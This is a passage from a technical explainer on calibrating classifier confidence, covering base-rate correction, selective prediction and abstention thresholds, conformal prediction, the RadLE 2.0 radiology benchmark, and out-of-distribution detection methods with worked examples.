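Correcting for a changed base rate means adding a constant to the logit difference. If the base rate moves from 50% to 1%, the constant is ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6, which turns a difference of 2.2 into −2.4. Platt scaling can learn this shift through its offset, but temperature scaling only divides the difference by a positive number, so 2.2 stays positive and the reported confidence stays above 50%.

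The formula assumes that malignant lesions look the same in the hospital and the screening clinic, and that benign lesions do too. This assumption may well fail, because cancers found in screening could be smaller and at an earlier stage than those in the hospital's test set. The classifier might then give a high score to fewer than 18% of the clinic's cancers. A tester in that position needs labelled cases from the clinic.

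### Rebalanced training data

Developers often create a base-rate problem on purpose by rebalancing their training data. When a disease is rare, a model can get high accuracy by always predicting that a patient is healthy, so they adjust the data until half the examples are positive. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested the effect on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar. They trained each model on the original data and on three rebalanced versions. One version dropped examples from the larger class, another duplicated examples from the smaller class, and the third used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. They then tested all four versions of each model at the original base rate.

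Rebalancing hardly changed how well the models separated patients with the outcome from those without it. The median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. But the median Brier score, where lower is better, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the dataset had, an XGBoost model had a Brier score of 0.027 when trained on the original data and 0.184 when trained on data with healthy cases dropped. Its AUROC was 0.83 in both cases. Assigning everybody a 4% risk would give a Brier score of 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.038, much better than the rebalanced model's.

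Most of this damage seems to come from the base-rate effect. In the coronary artery data, 11.1% of patients had the disease, so the formula predicts that models trained on balanced data will need a shift of ln(0.111/0.889) ≈ −2.08. Andersen and colleagues report that logistic regression needed a shift of between −2.05 and −2.12 with the three rebalancing methods and 0.05 with the original data.

SMOTE doesn't always fit this pattern, because its artificial cases also change what the smaller class looks like. For the XGBoost diabetes model, the predicted shift is −3.18. The measured shift was −3.42 after dropping cases and −3.27 after duplicating them, but only −1.81 after SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that, for models built from decision trees, the base-rate formula did not improve ECE after SMOTE, but isotonic regression repaired the calibration.

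However, recalibration could not always correct the overestimated risks in the simulations reported in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning*. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data and lowering the risk threshold for action if the model misses too many cases. This seems right whenever someone will read the output as a probability. Their evidence concerns tabular patient data, but the base-rate arithmetic is the same for photographs.

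### When to refit

A tester should recheck the correction after any change that could affect the confidence values or the accuracy, such as a new version of the model, a reworded prompt, a different camera or a different mix of patients. A company that offers a model over the internet may update it without much notice, so checking the correction on a small labelled sample every few months is a sensible precaution.

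How much to refit depends on what changed and how many labels are available. If only the base rate changed and the tester knows the new one, they can apply the formula without new labelled cases. A few hundred new labels are enough to fit a temperature, and usually the two numbers of Platt scaling, but rare outcomes require more. In the clinic where 1% of lesions are malignant, a random sample of 300 would contain about three cancers. Isotonic regression and Dirichlet calibration generally need larger samples because they fit more numbers.

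It's worth finding out why the old correction failed before refitting it. *Against reflexive recalibration* proposes tracing miscalibration to its causes, and describes a model that overestimated the risk of delirium among intensive-care patients in a multinational study. Differences in admission policies and sedation practices could explain the error. Lowering every risk estimate by the same amount would correct the average, but the estimates could still be too high in hospitals that sedate lightly and too low in those that sedate heavily. A separate correction for each hospital, or a model that takes sedation into account, would deal with the cause.

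### What recalibration cannot repair

Recalibration that uses only the confidence value can't separate inputs that have the same value. Classifier A reports 0.88 for every image, so its clear and ambiguous images would still share one value after any such correction. In the clinic where half the images are ambiguous, recalibration would change 0.88 to 0.775, which is right on average but too low for the clear images and too high for the ambiguous ones. MedGemma's stated confidence is nearly constant, so recalibrating it has almost the same problem.

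Using more information than the confidence value could help in principle. Tao and colleagues tested a method that sets each input's temperature from features of its logits, such as the gap between the top two. Trained on voted labels, it did no better than a single temperature for all inputs in any of the eight tests. They attribute this to the classifier's own uncertainty being only weakly related to disagreement among annotators. These tests don't show how well the method would work if trained on individual annotators' labels.

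A correction is also unreliable for kinds of input missing from the calibration set. In Ferdous's severe low-light condition, accuracy fell sharply while both confidence values barely changed, so a temperature fitted on well-lit photographs would have left the reported confidence far too high. Adding dark photographs to the calibration set would raise the fitted temperature, but would also lower confidence on the well-lit photographs that the model classifies correctly. Inputs unlike anything in the training data need a separate check, because their logits may be extreme for reasons unrelated to the labels.

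## Deciding when the system should withhold an answer

When a classifier's confidence is low, it can withhold its answer and leave the case to a person or request another photograph. This is called selective prediction. It can make even badly calibrated confidence values useful, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

### Threshold, coverage and selective risk

The system answers if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

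In the invented test of 800 clear and 200 ambiguous images, classifier A reports 0.88 confidence for every image. With a threshold of 0.80, it answers all 1,000 and gets 120 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 12%. Classifier B reports 0.95 for clear images and 0.60 for ambiguous ones, so at the same threshold it answers only the clear ones and gets 40 wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%.

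A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, adding answers from most to least confident. B's curve stays at 5% up to 80% coverage, then rises to 12% as the ambiguous images are added. A's confidence gives no reason to answer one image before another, so a tester could only withhold answers at random, and the curve is flat at 12%.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, where lower is better. With r(c) for the risk at coverage c, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, write it as

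AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1

This gives 0.120 for A and about 0.058 for B. Ranking all 120 mistakes last would still give about 0.008, because the mistakes count once coverage passes 88%. The area therefore depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and a more accurate classifier can have a lower area even if its confidence is less informative.

Systems that abstain at different rates are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers and the second far more right ones, but we can't tell from this which is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%. A fair comparison measures the risk of both models at the same coverage.

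### Chow's rule

The best threshold depends on what errors and referrals cost. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal trade-off in 1970. Suppose an error costs 10 and a referral costs 2, in any unit. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), so the system should refer the case when

10(1 − p) > 2, which means p < 0.80

In general, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a referral to the cost of an error. If a referral costs more than an error, the threshold is below zero and the system should always answer.

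The rule requires the true probability, but the system has only its confidence report. The table also includes the earlier classifier C, which reports confidence of 0.89 for clear images and 0.84 for ambiguous ones.

| | Images referred | Mistakes | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, threshold 0.80 | 0 | 120 | 1,200 |
| B, threshold 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 800 |
| C, threshold 0.80 | 0 | 120 | 1,200 |
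| C, threshold 0.85 | 200 | 40 | 800 |

The theoretical threshold fails for C because C is badly calibrated, but a slightly higher threshold brings its loss down to B's. A tester can find that threshold by trying several on labelled images and keeping the one with the lowest loss. No threshold helps A, because any threshold makes it either answer every image or refer every image.

Errors often differ in severity too. Suppose a missed cancer counts as a loss of 50, a false alarm as 5 and a referral to a doctor as 2, and let q be the probability that the lesion is malignant. The expected loss is 50q for answering "benign" and 5(1 − q) for answering "malignant". The system should therefore answer "benign" only if q is below 0.04, answer "malignant" only if q is above 0.60, and refer everything in between. It would refer a lesion it rates 95% likely to be benign but answer "malignant" for one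 it rates 65% likely to be malignant. A single threshold on the top confidence can't produce both decisions.

### Good ranking with worse calibration

C's behaviour also turns up in real data, in a milder form. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small image classifiers to tell normal from abnormal cervical cells. Their dataset has 917 microscope images of single cells, and they rotated the images so that each one served as a test image once. After temperature scaling, they compared the better classifier with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of both:

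| | Better single classifier | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first mistake | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The ensemble was worse calibrated but much better at giving its mistakes the lowest confidence. Albzour and Lam attribute both results to averaging, which they say pulls confidence towards the middle. In their account, this hurts calibration but also lowers the confidence of mistakes that only one of the classifiers makes with high confidence.

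The increase from 18.3% to 72.8% is less reliable than it looks, because each figure depends on a single image. The single classifier's most confident mistake came after about 168 correct answers, and one wrong reference label near the top of the list could have caused that. The difference in area is better evidence because the ensemble had the lower area in all five rounds of testing, though five overlapping rounds are still limited evidence.

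The ensemble also wouldn't necessarily be the better choice for a clinic. It missed four more abnormal cells, and Albzour and Lam point out that the area gives equal weight to missed abnormalities and false alarms. Almost three quarters of the images are abnormal, whereas most cells in a screening programme are normal. The study doesn't report whether cytologists disagree about the images the ensemble would have referred.

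Both this study and the example of A, B and C rank answers by the top probability. Entropy is another option, but it can put cases in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier chooses among five labels. On one image it gives two labels 50% each, and on another it gives one label 60% and the other four 10% each. The entropy is 1 bit for the first image and about 1.8 bits for the second, so a system using an entropy threshold would refer the second image first. But the top answer has a 50% chance of being wrong on the first image and only a 40% chance on the second.

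Hofman and colleagues prove more generally that the uncertainty measure should match the loss the user cares about. If the user counts wrong labels, the matching measure is one minus the top probability. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *When should we trust the annotation?*, which studies software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The top probability was a strong criterion that took little compute, and estimates of epistemic uncertainty did not improve on it.

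### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose a hospital will accept a selective risk of at most 5%. If it lowers the threshold until 5% of the accepted answers are wrong on labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on, the true risk will still be above 5% roughly half the time, because the measured rate is only an estimate. Trying many thresholds makes exceeding the limit more likely, since the one that looks best may have done well by chance.

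Jürgens and colleagues use a method called selection with guaranteed risk, which looks for a threshold such that

P(selective risk > r*) < δ

Here r* is the highest acceptable risk, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing a threshold whose true risk exceeds r*. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted answers and the mistakes among them, then computes the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. Among the thresholds for which this upper limit is at most r*, it chooses the one with the highest coverage.

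Say r* and δ are both 5%, and the hospital tests only one threshold, which accepts 500 images. With 15 mistakes, the measured risk is 3% and the upper limit is about 4.6%, so the threshold passes. With 20 mistakes, the measured risk is 4%, which is still below r*, but the upper limit is about 5.8%, so the threshold fails.

If the hospital tests ten thresholds, it has to split the allowed 5% chance of wrongly passing one equally among them, so each must pass at 99.5% certainty instead of 95%. Fifteen mistakes then give a limit of about 5.6%, which is too high, while twelve give about 4.8%, which is low enough.

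Showing that the error rate on accepted images is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 accepted images without a mistake. The ensemble in the Pap smear study made no mistakes on its 667 most confident images, but even if Albzour and Lam had fixed that cutoff beforehand, the true error rate could have been as high as about 0.45%. They found the cutoff by looking for the first mistake, so even that limit doesn't apply. They say the cutoff isn't clinically validated.

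### Returning a set of labels

A system can return a short list of labels instead of giving one answer or none. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees that the list contains the right label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%.

In the simplest version, the tester takes 999 labelled images that the classifier hasn't trained on and notes the probability it gave to the reference label of each. The tester then finds the cutoff that 900 of those probabilities reach. If the cutoff is 0.15, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A lesion with 70% for melanoma, 25% for ordinary mole and 5% for a harmless wart-like growth gets the first two labels, while a lesion with 97% for one label gets only that one. (900 is 90% of 1,000, because the new image counts as one more member of the group.)

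The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work. A poor classifier just produces longer lists.

If a system answers only when its list has a single label and refers all other cases, more than 10% of its answers can be wrong, because the 90% applies to all lists together. For example, if half the images get a single label, all the misses could be among them, and 20% of the system's answers would be wrong. To limit the error rate of accepted answers, it is better to use a method that controls selective risk directly.

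### Guarantees and ambiguous images

Both methods guarantee agreement with whatever labels the tester used, so voted labels cause the same problem here as in calibration. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on every image and the classifier reports exactly those probabilities. The voted label always has a probability of 0.70, so the cutoff is 0.70 and every list contains only the more popular label. The voted label is therefore always in the list, but a randomly chosen annotator's label is there only 70% of the time, well short of 90%.

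Stutz and colleagues reported this shortfall in 2023 for photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists disagreed. To correct it, they drew the reference labels at random from the annotator distribution, as Tao and colleagues later did for temperature scaling. In the 70/30 example, three in ten of the drawn labels have a probability of 0.30, so the cutoff drops to 0.30 and every list contains both labels.

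Thresholds chosen using voted labels are misleading in the same way. On those 70/30 images, the classifier's selective risk is 0% against voted labels and 30% against drawn ones, so a threshold that seems to guarantee an error rate below 5% may accept every contested image.

The guarantees also assume exchangeability, which means that if the new images and the labelled ones were shuffled together, they would be statistically indistinguishable. A new camera or a move to a screening clinic breaks that assumption and can also undo a recalibration.

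Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average. Lists that contain the right label for 97.5% of clear images and 60% of ambiguous ones reach exactly 90% overall if one image in five is ambiguous:

0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.90

More data won't fix this, because the method is working as designed. The tester can set a separate cutoff for each group of images, with its own guarantee, but the system must then be able to identify a new image's group. That works for groups based on camera model, which is recorded in the file, but not for groups based on how dermatologists would have voted. A practical substitute is to group images by something the system can compute, such as the gap between the top two probabilities, and then use labelled images to check how many ambiguous ones fall in the group with the more cautious cutoff.

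### "I don't know" in RadLE 2.0

A radiology test called RadLE 2.0 measures how well chatbots abstain. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

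Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', and Muse Spark 1.1 did best on an index of how well a model hands over cases it is unsure of. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The CRASH Lab says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more.

Models that behave very differently can reach the same total of 758. With up to 10 points per case, a model could do so by getting about 76 of the 200 cases right at full confidence and declining the other 124, with no confident misdiagnoses. If a confident mistake loses 10 points, a model could also do so by answering all 200 at full confidence and getting 69% right, with 62 confident misdiagnoses.

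The Decoder describes the scoring only in words. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses a matching number, and "I don't know" scores zero. It doesn't give the points for the lower confidence levels. If gains and losses match at every level too, the rule isn't proper. An answer that wins or loses g points and has a probability p of being right has an expected score of

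pg − (1 − p)g = (2p − 1)g

An intermediate confidence level is never the best choice. If p is above 0.5, the expected score grows with g, so the system does best by claiming the highest confidence. If p is below 0.5, every answer has a negative expected score, so it does best by saying "I don't know".

Larger penalties at high confidence would fix this. For example:

| Level | If right | If wrong | Best choice when p is |
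| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | below 0.50 |
| Low | +5 | −5 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Medium | +8 | −14 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| High | +10 | −32 | above 0.90 |

The flaw probably matters little for the ranked models if nobody trained them on this score, but it could become serious if developers started to optimise for it. The score also rewards a correct answer as much as it penalises a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. This is very low for a diagnosis. By Chow's rule, that threshold suits cases where an error is only twice as bad as a referral.

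The cases are meant to be hard, at least in the first version. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 50 cases as the complex kind that radiologists routinely struggle with. The results therefore show more about how models behave near the limits of their ability than about how often they would mislead someone with an ordinary broken wrist. Hard cases also aren't necessarily ambiguous, since a case can have a definite diagnosis that few people recognise.

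### Training a system to abstain

Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. One method, TruthRL, gives a language model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering is again worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with an ordinary threshold on three open models and three sets of written factual questions.

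At the same coverage, the model trained with TruthRL had a lower average risk than its starting model with a threshold. But it wasn't much better at choosing when to abstain. About 84% of its abstentions were on questions that the starting model had got wrong, compared with 85% for a threshold on a good confidence measure. Its lower risk came mostly from better answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model only to answer correctly and then added a threshold, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, and the risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons.

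That is a narrow win, but an operator can easily adjust the threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining. A threshold outside the model also doesn't change when a user argues with the answer, while a chatbot that says "I don't know" may give in.

None of this separates ambiguous inputs from inputs that the model gets wrong. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in videos of vesicles, tiny bubbles of fat that biologists use as models of cells. Two vesicles that look separate may still be joined by a microscopic neck, which can be faint or out of view in a flat video. When it is, the video doesn't contain enough evidence to tell whether they are joined.

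CHASE learns to predict the next frame of a video in two ways, once assuming that the vesicles are connected and once assuming that they aren't. If one prediction is clearly better, the system gives the corresponding answer. If both fit about equally well, that is a reason to abstain.

A second network learns from simulated videos when to abstain, using the simulator's record of which videos lack sufficient evidence. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer on a clear video, and 0.62 for a right answer on an ambiguous video. Penalizing right answers on ambiguous videos is unusual, but training on errors alone would treat a lucky guess as a success and teach the system to answer similar videos.

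Jhawar and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary group of classifiers whose abstention network was trained on the same ambiguity labels. At 80% coverage, the selective risk was nearly identical, but the share of abstentions that fell on ambiguous videos was 28 percentage points higher with the two competing explanations. Two systems can therefore have the same risk and coverage but abstain on different cases, so a tester who has marked the ambiguous inputs should report how many abstentions fall on them.

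The evidence from real vesicles is limited. Of 11 real cases, CHASE answered eight, all correctly, and abstained on the only disconnected pair. A system that always answered "connected" would have got the same eight right. The training also depends on a simulator that can identify which videos are ambiguous. For photographs, annotators' votes could be used instead, but each training image would need many votes.

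### Who gets the referred cases

Chow's rule as stated gives every referral a penalty of 2, as if the person who receives the case always classified it correctly. But a good abstention rule refers inputs that people also find hard, such as the lesion images that AI models misclassified and dermatologists struggled with.

גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, a Hebrew news article, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre. On difficult X-rays, the share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37%, while the professionals' confidence stayed very high. If a system withholds its answer and passes the case to a doctor, the doctor may therefore give no more warning of a mistake than the system would have.

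If h is the probability that the expert gets a referred case wrong, a referral costs 2 + 10h. The system should then refer a case only if

10(1 − p) > 2 + 10h, which means p < (1 − h) − 0.20

So the expert has to be more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on the same cases. B is right on 60% of ambiguous images, so referring them lowers the total cost only if the expert gets more than 80% right. If the expert gets 70% right, the total cost is 1,400, compared with 1,200 for answering everything.

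The decision to refer should depend on the expert's accuracy on referred cases, which is probably lower than on routine cases. Accuracy also varies between experts. On the first RadLE cases, Datta and colleagues report 83% for board-certified radiologists and 45% for trainees. With the same costs, the system should refer a case to the radiologist when its chance of being right is below 63%, but to the trainee only when it is below 25%.

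A referral is most useful when it brings new evidence, such as a biopsy, a better photograph or the patient's account of whether the mole has changed. A second look at the same ambiguous photograph only adds another opinion. If a post is abusive on one reasonable reading and harmless on another, a referral may just replace the system's choice with one moderator's.

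## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Referring low-confidence cases for review doesn't catch an unfamiliar input that gets high confidence. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs receives a photograph of a truck. The classifier learned features that separate cats from dogs, perhaps ear shape or muzzle length, but never had to tell animals from vehicles. If the truck's wing mirrors activate the same features as pointed ears, the classifier may label it "cat" with high confidence.

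In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

An out-of-distribution detector is an additional check for inputs unlike the training data. It scores how unfamiliar each input seems and flags the input when the score passes a threshold.

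### Four families of detector

The simplest detectors reuse the softmax output. They raise an alarm when the top probability is low or the entropy is high:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the probability of label c. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a 50/50 split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which equals 1 bit.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = −ln Σ e^(f_c)

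Here f_c is the logit for label c, and higher energy suggests a less familiar input. An input with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 gets the same 82% confidence as one with logits of −7.0 and −8.5, but their energies are −2.2 and 6.8. An energy detector could therefore flag the second input and pass the first.

Distance detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

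D = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the new input's features, μ_c is their average for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A value 3 units from the average adds 1 to the distance for the first feature and 36 for the second, where a deviation that large is much more unusual.

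Density models estimate p(x), how probable an input is under the training distribution, and flag inputs for which −ln p(x) is high. Related detectors use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. These detectors add noise to the input, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original.

### How researchers test them

Researchers score a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. AUROC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. A lower FPR@95 is better. Results depend heavily on how different the unfamiliar inputs are, so researchers often report "near" and "far" cases separately. For a cat–dog classifier, a fox would be a near case and a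 truck a far one.

The tester also has to check that the supposedly unfamiliar inputs are unlike the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that got an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing, on memos. Memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they were in the training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the models, the detector scored 0.911 on the same class.

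### Uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

Suppose the cat–dog classifier has an entropy detector with its threshold at 0.5:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Entropy | Alarm? | Unfamiliar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear view of a cat | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.13 | No | No |
| Furry animal, half hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| Truck | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.10 | No | Yes |

The detector flags the ambiguous animal but not the truck. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the truck would flag all three photographs. Using the top probability instead has the same problem, because it ranks the photographs in the same order.

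Energy sometimes ranks the two inputs correctly. If the animal's logits are 3.0 and 3.0, its energy is −3.7. If the truck's logits are 0.9 and −3.0, its energy is −0.9, so it looks less familiar than the animal. But if the truck's logits are 5.9 and 2.0, its confidence is still 98% and its energy is −5.9, so it looks more familiar than the animal.

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty-based detectors do not distinguish uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. They tested this on ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several categories, which they identified from human annotations. Image networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar ones, and the detectors separated them from photographs of unseen categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A photograph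 of a cat beside a dog differs somewhat from one of an animal that could be either, but a classifier can reasonably divide its confidence in both cases.

*Logit Disagreement* (2025) also reports that entropy can't efficiently separate pictures of clothing from handwritten digits when some of the digits are ambiguous. A review of driving systems, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), concludes that entropy detects unfamiliar inputs reliably only when none of the familiar inputs are ambiguous.

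Classifiers are also often confident on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on three collections of unfamiliar images: textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and unseen ImageNet categories. With a threshold on the top probability set to accept 95% of familiar images, the models also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. With entropy, energy or the highest logit instead, they still accepted more than 60%. For pictures of striped surfaces, all four scores were about as good as guessing.

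A detector with an FPR@95 of 66.5% is even less useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were unfamiliar, it would catch about a third of the 100 and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, the four scores accepted 95–96% of sentence pairs from SNLI and 83–88% of examples from a question-answering dataset. The SNLI result is weak evidence of failure because, although those pairs come from image captions, the task and labels are the same as in training, so a good model should probably answer them.

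### Distance depends on the learned features

Distance detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the network hasn't learned features that distinguish them from the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The training task had not required the network to tell the two apart.

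To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might do better. However, *MOOD* (2026), a study of 15 detectors on materials data, found that a more flexible classifier's AUROC differed from a linear one's by only 0.023 on average.

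The features often contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the distance formula obscures it by also counting irrelevant differences. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset, Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for unseen ImageNet categories made the method worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist images, so a developer can't tell which features to keep without knowing what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will appear.

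In *MOOD*, a classifier trained with unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.7 to 1.0 on some tasks, while the best ordinary detector stayed around 0.5 to 0.6. On other tasks, both were near chance. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and images. A classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs scored 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it.

### Remedies that Li and colleagues tried

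Combining uncertainty with distance helped some models on the texture collection but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. If a model gives dogs and cats the same features, it also gives them the same logits, so adding the two scores can't separate them.

Larger models did better. For unseen ImageNet categories, the top probability's FPR@95 fell from 83% with a small network to 56% with a very large one trained on internet-scale data. But even with the large model's features, the linear classifier trained on both kinds of image had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below perfect. That would be good enough for many uses, but the best ordinary detector did much worse. Some of the apparent gain from larger training sets arose because the models had already seen the "unfamiliar" categories. Models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included those categories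 were much better at detecting them, though hardly more accurate on the familiar ones.

A method called outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a set of unrelated images:

loss = average loss on training images + α × average loss on outliers

The target for outliers is an equal probability for every label, and α sets how much the outliers count. This improved detection on most of the collections tested, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known objects in changed conditions, such as blurred images or photographs from another source. An operator who uses the classifier with a new camera would therefore get better detection of unfamiliar inputs but less accurate labels for known objects.

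Adding an "anything else" label has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Ensembles may also help detect unfamiliar inputs, since separately trained networks might disagree about a truck if the training data contained none. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, even though trucks remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment, detection got worse with more data. But they varied only the last layer and kept the features fixed, which limited how much the models could disagree. Young's coin-toss example shows that more data from one region need not reduce uncertainty about another. The objection is therefore strongest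 for models whose behaviour is almost completely determined by the familiar data, and weaker for ensembles of whole networks.

Density models seem closer to what the operator needs, but they supply only part of it. By Bayes' rule:

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × prior odds

A model of the training data estimates only p(x | familiar), the probability of an input given that it is familiar. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density model that tracks breeds would therefore rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than an ordinary cat. In a test with real images, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar.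 It could accurately reconstruct many of them even though it hadn't trained on them.

### When detectors work

Li and colleagues make a strong case that no score of these kinds is right for every unfamiliar input. But a flawed measure can still catch the inputs an operator expects. In Balachandran's corrected tests, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86 to 0.94 on four types of document left out of training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tested four simple detectors for questions outside a text system's subject area, and their accuracy averaged 0.88 to 0.95 over 16 areas. A developer who knows the likely shift can also collect examples of it and choose the features or the "anything else" label to suit it.

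The best detector depends on the network as well as the inputs. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on two types of image network, using several training methods. For catching ordinary mistakes on familiar images, simple scores based on the softmax output did best on both types. For unfamiliar images, the results were:

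| Network | Slightly unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network trained from scratch | Energy and highest logit | Scores based on distances to class averages, decision boundaries or neighbours |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | No consistent winner | Mostly scores based on what remains after simplifying the features |

Choosing detectors using only measurements of how a network's training features cluster worked well between two convolutional networks, but on ImageNet models and vision transformers it did about as well as choosing a shortlist of the same size at random. An operator therefore still needs to test several scores on the actual system. The comparison left out familiar images that the network had misclassified. This keeps ordinary errors separate from unfamiliar inputs, but it probably removes many ambiguous images, so the results are limited evidence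 about false alarms on those images.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that familiar examples alone aren't always enough to learn a reliable detector, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite set of examples is compatible with too many possible boundaries. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that never flags anything is wrong 10% of the time, and without further assumptions no method can guarantee an error rate below 9%.

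Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are at least a known distance apart. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. Detection is also learnable if there is a known limit on how sharply the density of either kind of input can change. In both cases, the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance only if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size.

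These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. A detector that measures distance between features can identify unfamiliar inputs only if their features differ from those of the training data, and the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

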